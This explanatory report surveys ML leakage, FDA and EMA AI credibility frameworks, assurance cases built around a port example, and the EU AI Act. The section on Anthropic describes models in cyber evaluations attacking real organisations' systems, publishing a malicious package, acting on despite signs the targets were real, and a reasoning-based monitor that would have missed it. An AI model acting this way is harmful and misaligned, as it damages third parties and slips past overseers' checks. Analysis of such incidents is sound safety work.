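Kapoor and Narayanan brought these problems to wide attention in a 2023 survey. They collected 22 earlier reviews and found leakage affecting at least 294 papers in 17 fields, though *scicode-lint* (2026) gives the number of papers as 329. They also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. The survey shows that leakage is widespread, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all papers affected because it counted only papers in which reviewers had already found errors.

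*scicode-lint* reports that Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis. Not all of those results are necessarily wrong. Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced different kinds of leakage into models that predict personal traits from brain scans. Performance was greatly inflated when measurements were chosen before the data was split into training and test sets, or when the same people appeared in both sets. Other kinds of leakage had minor effects. The problem was worse in small datasets.

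Repeating a study with the same data and code does not reveal leakage, because the code produces the same inflated score each time. Software can help prevent leakage. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a package that keeps related samples together, prepares the data within each training set and audits finished models for common kinds of leakage. A case study on gene activity reached materially different conclusions with and without these safeguards. But a program can keep two scans of one patient together only if the data identify the patient, and deciding whether a doctor would have had a test result in time takes medical knowledge. The most convincing check is to stop changing the model and then test it on newly collected cases.

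### How drug regulators decide what evidence to require

A regulator may have to decide on a drug before anyone can fully check an AI result that supports the application. The FDA published a draft framework for such cases in January 2025. According to *AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025), the framework applies when AI produces information that supports a regulatory decision about a drug. It does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, since later experiments test the AI's suggestions.

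The framework asks whether a model's output is credible for one context of use. The FDA illustrates it with an imaginary drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. The company wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay in hospital for monitoring. The seven steps would run roughly as follows:

1. Define the question. Which participants can safely go home?
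2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will inform the decision. In this case, the model decides alone.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high, because a participant whom the model wrongly sends home could have the reaction far from help.
4. Plan how to establish credibility. The plan describes the model, its training and test data, the measures of performance and their uncertainty, in more detail the higher the risk. Companies can discuss it with the FDA early on.
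5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Because the reaction is rare, the plan should measure what proportion of the participants sent home have it, rather than the model's overall accuracy. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this proportion is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such participants with no reactions among them, which is more than most trials enrol.

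When the evidence is too weak, the company can collect more data or change the model. It can also reduce the model's influence or add controls, for example by having a doctor review every case or keeping all participants in hospital for the hours when most reactions occur. If none of this is enough, the company has to revise or abandon the proposed use.

The FDA's other example shows how much the model's influence matters. A camera system checks whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. An error could still harm a patient, but staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch before release. Because the system is not the only safeguard, the company needs less evidence about it than it would otherwise need. This reasoning holds only if the independent measurements are reliable.

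The draft sets no numerical thresholds for risk or adequacy, so two companies could rate the same model differently. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar position in a reflection paper it adopted in 2024. It expects more scrutiny where AI poses a high risk to patients or has a large effect on a regulatory decision. It is stricter than the FDA draft in that a high-risk model must not keep learning as results come in during a late-stage trial on which approval depends, because the model used for the last patients would then in effect differ from the one used for the first. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which include a clear context of use and testing in proportion to risk.

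In March 2025 the EMA also issued a favourable opinion on a particular tool, AIM-NASH, which grades liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a form of fatty liver disease. A pathologist must verify each reading. The agency concluded that readings by the tool and one pathologist varied less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. Lower variation makes it easier for a trial to detect an improvement in the grades. But a company still has to show that patients whose grades improve are less likely to go on to liver failure, because consistent biopsy readings cannot establish this.

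## How do assurance frameworks justify putting a system into use?

A drug company that follows the FDA's draft steps ends up with a file of test results, and somebody has to decide whether they are good enough. An assurance case adds a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date soon after they took effect, if not before. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls. The approach later spread to railways, offshore oil platforms,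 defence and cars.

### A short case for the port

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and it needs a context of use. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

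Suppose the port wants to use Version 3 of its forecasting model to plan the two deep berths in calm weather. Its assurance case might look like this (the figures are invented for illustration).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Wrong forecasts will put at most 1 deep-berth ship in 20,000 aground |
| Context | Version 3, the two deep berths, calm weather, ship positions less than ten minutes old |
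| Argument | Such a grounding needs a wrong forecast and a failure to catch its effects, so the port multiplies the two rates |
| Claim A | At most 1 forecast in 200 is wrong |
| Evidence for A | No wrong forecasts for 640 ships over 320 days |
| Claim B | At most 1 wrong forecast in 100 puts a ship aground, because the berth-checking program blocks unsafe assignments |
| Evidence for B | Planners worked through 350 wrong forecasts in a simulator without a grounding |
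| Assumption | The latest depth survey is still correct |

At €20 million per grounding, the limit in the top claim matches the port's maximum expected loss of €1,000 per ship.

Engineers often draw such a case as a tree, using a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that these diagrams leave much to expert judgement, including whether a claim needs all of the claims beneath it or only one. The port's top claim needs both A and B, so if the simulator evidence turns out to be worthless, the top claim is unsupported despite the forecasts' good record.

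### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

A harbour pilot offers a rebutting defeater. She remembers a tanker that arrived four hours late in March after the model forecast it would be on time. One error in 640 ships would raise the 95% upper bound on the error rate to about 0.74%, and claim A would no longer have enough support. Staff check the logs and find that the old model made that forecast, so the objection fails.

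The undercutting defeaters weaken the case more. The case covers only calm weather, but 64 of the 640 ships arrived in storms. The remaining 576 arrivals give an upper bound of 0.52% on the error rate, just over the limit of 0.5%. The port needs 22 more calm-weather arrivals without an error, which would take 11 calm days.

Claim B has a worse problem because the berth-checking program uses the water depth at the planned time of arrival, and the simulator kept the tide constant. If a ship arrives six hours late, the water may be much shallower than the depth the program used. The port could have the program use the lowest depth expected that day and then repeat the simulation. This would reduce berthing time, since a few ships would have to wait for a higher tide.

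The wrong forecasts in the simulator may also differ from the ones Version 3 would make. Version 3 might be wrong mainly about ships with failing engines, which are also the hardest to keep from running aground. The port has no quick answer to this, but it could add such ships to the simulator or require a tug for any ship that reports engine trouble.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) describe two views of whether a case becomes stronger when an objection to it fails. On the first view, the argument only returns to where it stood before, while on the second it gains some strength because somebody looked for a flaw and did not find one. The second view has led to scores such as 3|4, which means that the team has resolved three of four known objections, or "defeaters". But the score gives a trivial objection, such as a misspelt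 ship's name, the same weight as a serious one about the tide, and a team could improve it by raising objections that are easy to answer.

### An assumption that failed at Anthropic

Assumptions are dangerous because people tend not to test them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on tests in which its Claude models tried to break into computers in fictional scenarios. To measure what the models could do, the tests ran them without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. Running models this way is safe only if the test environment is sealed off.

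In some cybersecurity evaluations, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew about the connection. In four incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

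An assurance case for these tests would have had to include the assumption that the test machines could not reach the internet, and a reviewer could have asked what evidence supported it. The company later listed checking every internet route before testing as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The investigation also relied on weak evidence at first. In July Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic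 conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

One possible safeguard had the same weakness. A monitor that judged Mythos 5 partly by its written reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning described the environment as simulated. Anyone who multiplied the failure rates of the model and the monitor, as the port multiplies its two rates, would have greatly underestimated the danger. (Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour when the company tested them.)

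### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter method after seeing ordinary assurance cases work poorly when engineers applied them to machine learning. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask teams to search actively for defeaters and record them, because people who want to launch a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. A team may even write a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

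Assurance 2.0 also restricts the kinds of step an argument may contain. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) list the original five in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A step can make a vague claim specific, replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into parts, calculate something, or bring in evidence. Each step can carry a side claim stating the conditions under which it is valid. When the port multiplies its two rates, the side claim is that the simulated errors resemble the real ones. A reviewer who sees this written down could ask for proof without knowing anything about failing engines.

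Assurance arguments usually introduce evidence in two steps. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what it means. For example, "Version 3 made no wrong forecasts for 576 ships" is a measured claim, and "Its long-run error rate is at most 0.5%" is a useful claim. The port can infer the second from the first only if its records are correct and the ships are independent.

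To judge whether evidence can separate a true claim from a false one, assessors can use a confirmation measure, such as

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)].

Suppose for simplicity that Version 3 is either a good model with an error rate of 0.1% or a bad one with an error rate of 1%. A good model has a 56% chance of making 576 correct forecasts in a row and a bad one has a 0.3% chance, so this record is about 180 times as likely from a good model. Now suppose the supplier also sends a quality certificate, which it gives to 95% of its good models and 90% of its bad ones. A good model is only 1.06 times as likely as a bad one to have the certificate, so even a genuine certificate is almost no help to the port in judging which kind it has.

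Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, examine confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, the search for defeaters, and the risks that remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment, though this is not the same as certainty. A team may accept a remaining doubt if it can show that the risk is negligible.

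Practitioners still have to decide which remaining doubts are negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Completing the exercise required assuming that one remaining doubt, about how promptly misuse would be detected, was minor. The paper concluded that the method provides a framework but leaves practitioners to set the thresholds.

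Chen and colleagues add that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that a team has covered every relevant subject. For self-driving cars, they propose examining each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. At the port, the "environment" heading might have prompted someone to mention the tide, though a checklist like this can't reveal the flaw by itself.

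### AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components

Assurance 2.0 applies to any system, so it gives little specific help with training data or model selection. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provide that help in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Their six-stage method, developed at the University of York, combines reusable patterns for the argument with a process for producing the evidence while engineers build the model.

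| Stage | What the port would have to show |
|---|---|
| Scoping | How a wrong forecast could lead to a grounding |
| Safety requirements | Why an error rate of 0.5% in calm weather is low enough |
| Data management | That the data include enough large ships, with correct arrival times |
| Model learning | Why engineers chose this model and these settings |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on ships it has not seen |
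| Deployment | That it still does so with the live data feed, the scheduler and the planners |

Writing the requirements before training the model prevents a common mistake. Engineers who train the model first may set the required accuracy at whatever it happens to achieve.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the machine-learning component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The process requires 34 separate items of evidence for that component alone. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. A model could therefore satisfy them all and still treat small shipping lines unfairly. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS concentrates on development, relies on manual work and does not fully cover systems that keep learning in use.

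### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A numerical measure of confidence would be useful because a case may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

risk = P(case is right) × risk if right + P(case is wrong) × risk if wrong.

If the port's case is right, the risk of a grounding is at most 1 in 20,000. Suppose that if the case is wrong, 10% of forecasts are wrong and the risk is 1 in 1,000. With 95% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, twice the figure in the top claim. Halving the error rate would reduce the overall risk to about 1 in 13,600, while raising confidence in the case to 99% would reduce it to about 1 in 16,800. The port might therefore gain more from rechecking its argument than from improving its model.

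The problem is how the 95% is calculated. Most methods combine experts' ratings of each piece of evidence, working from the bottom of the argument to the top. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined 12 such proposals and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. The published papers on the other three had no suitable worked example to build on.

One of their examples has 21 hazards. The table shows how strongly one method supports the claim that the system is safe.

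| Version of the argument | Calculated support |
|---|---|
| Good evidence about all 21 hazards | 0.80 |
| Strong evidence against the control of one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same, with 19 well-controlled hazards counted as one | 0.08 |

In the second row, the method accepts the argument because the other hazards hide the dangerous one. In the third row, the system and evidence are the same, but the method rejects the argument because the hazards are grouped differently. When Graydon and Holloway tested another method by cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%.

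Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that these methods try to do too much at once. In Assurance 2.0, assessors deal with defeaters and check the logic before they calculate anything. If the evidence shows that one hazard is out of control, the claim about that hazard is false, and the argument fails before assessors average anything.

They also no longer recommend their earlier formula for general use. It multiplied the confidence in all supporting claims, so 100 claims at 99% each gave only 37%, however sensible the argument. In their new method, the calculation depends on why the argument has several parts, and multiplication is still right for some arguments. When the parts cover separate groups of concerns, they average the confidence in each part. When different methods, such as testing and code analysis, address the same concerns, combining them can raise confidence. They still multiply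 the result by the confidence in a side claim, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete, so doubt about that claim reduces the overall confidence proportionally.

This answers the most extreme counterexamples, but it relies heavily on the judgement that a claim is true. If assessors accept 19 claims at 99% and one at 80%, the average is still 98%, so the weak claim barely affects the result. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They argue that the numbers are still useful for spotting such claims, which is true if people read the individual figures as well as the average.

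A method for quantifying confidence can avoid the known counterexamples and still give inaccurate figures. Graydon and Holloway proposed more direct tests: different assessors should reach similar figures for the same argument, small differences in how people write an argument should not change the result much, and higher confidence should go with fewer accidents. They found that one of the 12 proposals came with an experiment, on 31 students, and one came with a survey of 21 safety experts, which could show whether experts liked the method but not whether it worked.

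Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that they, too, were wary of formal methods. They preferred qualitative methods and most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. Their reasons for avoiding formal methods included extra work, too little guidance and doubts about the results. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

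*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much extra work these methods require for an argument with about 350 elements, a typical size among six published cases.

| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
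| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 34 |

Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, uses words such as "low" and "certain" to describe confidence. Bayesian networks use probabilities, and Dempster–Shafer methods also represent what assessors do not know.

Diemert and Weber did not time any assessors. Their model assumes five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about the argument, figures they say they chose by intuition. These figures largely determine the result. Rating the 132 items of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus, and the Dempster–Shafer method takes about twice as long mainly because assessors must answer two questions about each item. Even 50 hours would be a short time to spend on a system that could put a ship aground, so the lack of evidence that the numbers are right is a better reason for caution than the time required.

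### Updating a case from operation

A case describes a system at one point in time, so the port needs to know when its case no longer holds. A safety performance indicator links a measurement taken while the system is in use to a particular claim. For claim A, the indicator might be whether all deep-berth forecasts on a given day were right. If the indicator crosses its threshold, staff know which part of the argument is in doubt.

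Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to update the numbers automatically. After r good results and s bad ones, they calculate

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

Eight good days and two bad ones give a belief of 67% in the claim. If the next ten days include one bad one, simply adding the counts raises belief to 17 ÷ 22, or 77%, even though the system has just failed again. The researchers therefore add the new counts and then move part of the belief into disbelief whenever there is a violation, so that a bad result lowers confidence immediately while good results raise it slowly.

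They tried this on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks, checking in groups of ten video frames how often it missed at least half of the cones. Belief fell after violations and recovered slowly. The demonstration took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. It also assumed that successive groups of frames are independent, which is not true of the port's stormy days. A drawback of the slow recovery is that once the score returns to its old level, people may forget the failure without finding out why it happened.

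Evidence may also have to lapse when the system changes. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built software that attaches each piece of evidence to the configuration that produced it. They used it on an AI tool that looks for bugs in code, and when they replaced the tool's language model, the software discarded the evidence about the old one. If required evidence is missing, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than a pass. Recalculating the verdict took about a thousandth of a second, not counting the much slower work of testing the new model. If the port installs Version 4, the 576 correct forecasts it has already recorded stop supporting claim A, and the port has to collect new ones or show why the old record still applies.

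### Frameworks that examine something else

An assurance case concerns one claim about one system. Other frameworks examine the organisation behind the system, the setting in which people use it, or whether it is fit for approval in a regulated industry. All of them could produce favourable reports about the same port, but those reports would mean different things.

| Framework | What it examines | Who judges | Evidence | Can the result be a failure? |
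|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risks | Usually the organisation itself | Its own policies, measurements and records | No, there is no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Internal auditors, or an outside body for a certificate | Policies, risk assessments, records, interviews | Yes, but the organisation fails, not a model |
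| Z-Inspection | A system in its setting | A team from several disciplines | Documents, interviews, scenarios of use | It gives recommendations rather than a fixed pass or fail |
| capAI | A system through its life cycle | Mainly the provider | A review protocol, a datasheet and a scorecard | Yes, a review can find requirements unmet |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI application | Developers or outside assessors | Documented risks, criteria, tests and safeguards | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
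| EASA's approach | An AI system in aviation | The aviation authority | Evidence on safety, data, learning and human factors | Yes, the authority can withhold approval |

NIST's framework organises the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for similar work that an outside body can audit. To earn a certificate, the port would have to show that it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects mistakes. An auditor could find that the port does all this even if Version 3 was wrong about one ship in ten. The certificate is useful evidence that the port is likely to notice such a problem and act on it, but it can't replace the evidence for claim A.

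Z-Inspection starts from the people a system affects. A team, which might include engineers, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field, works through scenarios of how the system would be used and looks for conflicts between values. At the port, the team might ask a tug captain what happens when the schedule changes at midnight, or ask residents about ships waiting offshore with their engines running. The team can find problems that nobody thought to include in the technical requirements. But another team might notice different problems, and the port could ignore the recommendations.

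capAI, which researchers at Oxford and Bologna published in 2022, is closer to an internal audit. It follows a system from design to retirement and was written to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act while the law was still a draft. Lupo and colleagues group capAI with Z-Inspection as reviews that depend on human judgement. They consider such reviews well suited to adoption and periodic reassessment, but too slow to repeat after every change.

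The assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors first decide how much harm a failure in each dimension could do. Where the potential harm is high, they require measurable criteria and evidence that the safeguards meet them, then judge the remaining risk. Finally, they consider conflicts between dimensions. The catalogue resembles an assurance case, but it is organised around a fixed list of dimensions rather than a claim about a particular hazard. An assessment of a port's system could therefore address every dimension and still miss a specific hazard such as the tide.

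Aviation regulators have the clearest power to refuse a system, since an aircraft can't legally fly without approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for AI that assists a person, which it calls Level 1. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes that guidance as the agency's first usable text for safety-related machine learning. EASA later extended it to Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. In November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. The proposal is not binding, so a manufacturer could use it to prepare evidence but not to claim approval.

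### Do good assessments predict fewer failures?

No published evidence appears to show that AI systems with a strong assurance case, a certificate or a good assessment score fail less often than comparable systems without one. One reason, which Graydon and Holloway noted in 2016, is that accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential, so researchers have little to compare. The nearest evidence concerns tests rather than frameworks. FDA recalls were less common among AI medical devices that had a clinical performance study, although the link was weaker after adjustment for other differences.

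A study of whether assurance cases reduce failures would have to be large. If 4% of unassessed systems had a serious failure each year and assessment cut this to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for differences between organisations, because careful ones are more likely to write assurance cases and might have fewer failures even without them.

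It would be much easier to test whether reviewers can find faults. Someone could take ten sound assurance cases, plant a flaw in five of them, such as an assumption that the tide is constant or a test record from the wrong model, and give all ten to reviewers without saying which are flawed. If most reviewers approved the flawed cases, the port would have little reason to rely on their approval of its own case. If they found most of the flaws, that would show that review can catch mistakes before they affect a ship, though it wouldn't prove that assurance cases prevent groundings.

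## How did the European Union turn human-centred trustworthy AI into law?

Most organisations can choose whether to write an assurance case. But from December 2027, the European Union (EU) AI Act will require providers of some AI systems to produce much of the same evidence, including risk assessments, test results and technical documentation. The Act, passed in 2024, grew out of voluntary ethical guidelines.

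### From ethical guidelines to a self-assessment list

The European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI published its guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its effects on society. They give advice on ethics and robustness but leave legal compliance to existing law.

The group derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system does and, as far as possible, why it produced a particular result. The principles can conflict. Predictive policing, for example, may prevent crimes but subject people to surveillance that restricts their freedom. The group offered no formula for such cases and asked organisations to justify and document their choices. It then turned the principles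 into seven key requirements, including transparency and human oversight.

In July 2020, after a trial with more than 350 participants, the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The rule about stopping a system shows how an ethical principle became law. The principle of human autonomy led to the requirement of human oversight, and ALTAI then included a question about whether a system had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them in this way. Organisations faced no penalty for answering "no" to the ALTAI question, but providers that leave out the control will be breaking the law once the duty applies.

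### What "human-centred" commits the EU to

The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not define "human-centric", but its preamble describes AI as a tool for people that should ultimately increase human well-being.

In practice, the term commits the EU to judging AI by its effects on people, even when the technology works as intended. A program that scored citizens' social behaviour with perfect accuracy would still be illegal if the scores led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The term also commits the EU to effective human oversight of high-risk systems, although a person doesn't have to make every decision. It does not give the people affected a say in the design; the Act would not require a provider to ask residents near a port about its scheduling system, for example.

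### Which ethical requirements became duties

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The table compares them with the seven requirements of 2019.

| Requirement of 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems | What stayed voluntary or depends on other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it (Art. 14) | Wider effects on users' autonomy |
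| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Art. 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Anything stricter than an "appropriate" level |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and suitability of data (Art. 10) | Privacy depends mainly on data protection law |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, logs and instructions for deployers (Arts. 11–13) | Explanations beyond those that other articles require |
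| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for harmful bias and correcting it (Art. 10) | Diverse development teams and involving those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in these articles | Reducing environmental impact |
| Accountability | Documented risks and automatic logs (Arts. 9, 11 and 12) | Independent audits, in most cases |

The duties are much less specific than the port's own rules. The port requires 99.5% accuracy at its deep berths, but Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level, which the provider must state in the instructions. The EU has left the details to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but doesn't require evidence that their oversight improves decisions.

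For systems that are not high-risk, nearly all of this remains voluntary. A few other duties apply, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways in which a system becomes high-risk:

- **Regulated products.** The system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product has to undergo an assessment by an outside body. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.
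- **Listed uses.** The system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

Within the eight areas of Annex III, only the uses it names count as high-risk. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does not profile people and poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify.

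The European Commission adds that human involvement doesn't by itself change the classification. If berth planning were a listed use, having a planner approve every schedule would not exempt the port from the rules.

The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise the result. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding a high-risk use in its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use. These guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

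### What providers and deployers have to do

The provider has most of the duties. It must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, run a quality management system, have the system assessed before sale, attach the CE mark to show that it complies with EU law, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess how certain listed uses could affect fundamental rights.

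For most listed uses, the provider assesses the system itself. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only listed ones whose assessment can involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Even then, the provider can assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Where that law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

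Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, but it lets the company selling a system judge the evidence for that system. So although NIST advises that people who did not build a model should verify it, EU law does not generally require this.

A deployer can also become a provider. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month during an outbreak, adds fairness constraints and changes its explanations. The hospital's engineers also modify it. Its accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment.

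Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not planned in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Even if accuracy stays the same, the change could affect compliance, because the new explanations might make the system harder to oversee. If the hospital's engineers made the substantial modification, the hospital would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing.

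### A port, a hospital and a laboratory

The following table applies the rules to five systems.

| System | Status under the AI Act | Who assesses it before use | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port's forecasts and berth schedule | Not high-risk | No assessment required | – |
| Software that assigns dock workers' shifts based on their past behaviour | High-risk, listed use | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
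| A hospital's sepsis alert | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency-department triage software | High-risk, listed use | The provider, or a notified body if medical device law requires one | 2 December 2027 |
| A model built and used only for research | Exempt | No assessment required | – |

The port's system is not high-risk under the AI Act, even though it could contribute to a €20 million grounding. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives transport as an example of critical infrastructure, but road traffic is the only form of transport listed in that part of Annex III. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a narrow gateway because a system must also be intended as a safety component. The berth-checking program has a safety purpose,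 but it is for shipping, which is not listed. It may not even meet the Act's definition of AI, because it is a short program of fixed rules.

"High-risk" in EU law is therefore narrower than "high-stakes" in ordinary language. The port would still have to obey maritime and data protection law, but the AI Act would not require anyone to show that the forecasts are accurate enough for deep berths. Its shift-planning software would face much stricter rules, because Annex III covers tools that assign work based on people's behaviour.

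A sepsis alert sold in the EU would normally count as a medical device, because doctors use it to decide on treatment. Article 10 addresses one weakness of Epic's model by requiring data suited to the setting where hospitals will use the system. But this duty falls on the provider and doesn't guarantee that the system will be tested in each hospital.

The triage software could qualify as high-risk by both routes. If it does, Regulation 2026/1744 requires its provider to follow the medical device procedure, but sets no separate start date for systems that qualify both ways. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies because triage is a listed use.

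The research exemption covers AI systems and models, and their outputs, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory could use such a model to predict protein structures without meeting any of the Act's requirements. The exemption would end if a hospital then used the model to choose patients' treatment, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. A separate exemption covers research and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

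A scientist's use of a general-purpose chatbot does not exempt it, because its developer did not build it only for research. But using it to analyse data would not normally make it high-risk.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The high-risk duties should have started in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The EU responded with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

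Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The May date may reflect the political agreement that came before the formal votes.

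| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Commission adds requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Other product laws that overlap with the Act | Both sets of rules apply | Commission can limit AI Act duties where the product law protects people equally well |
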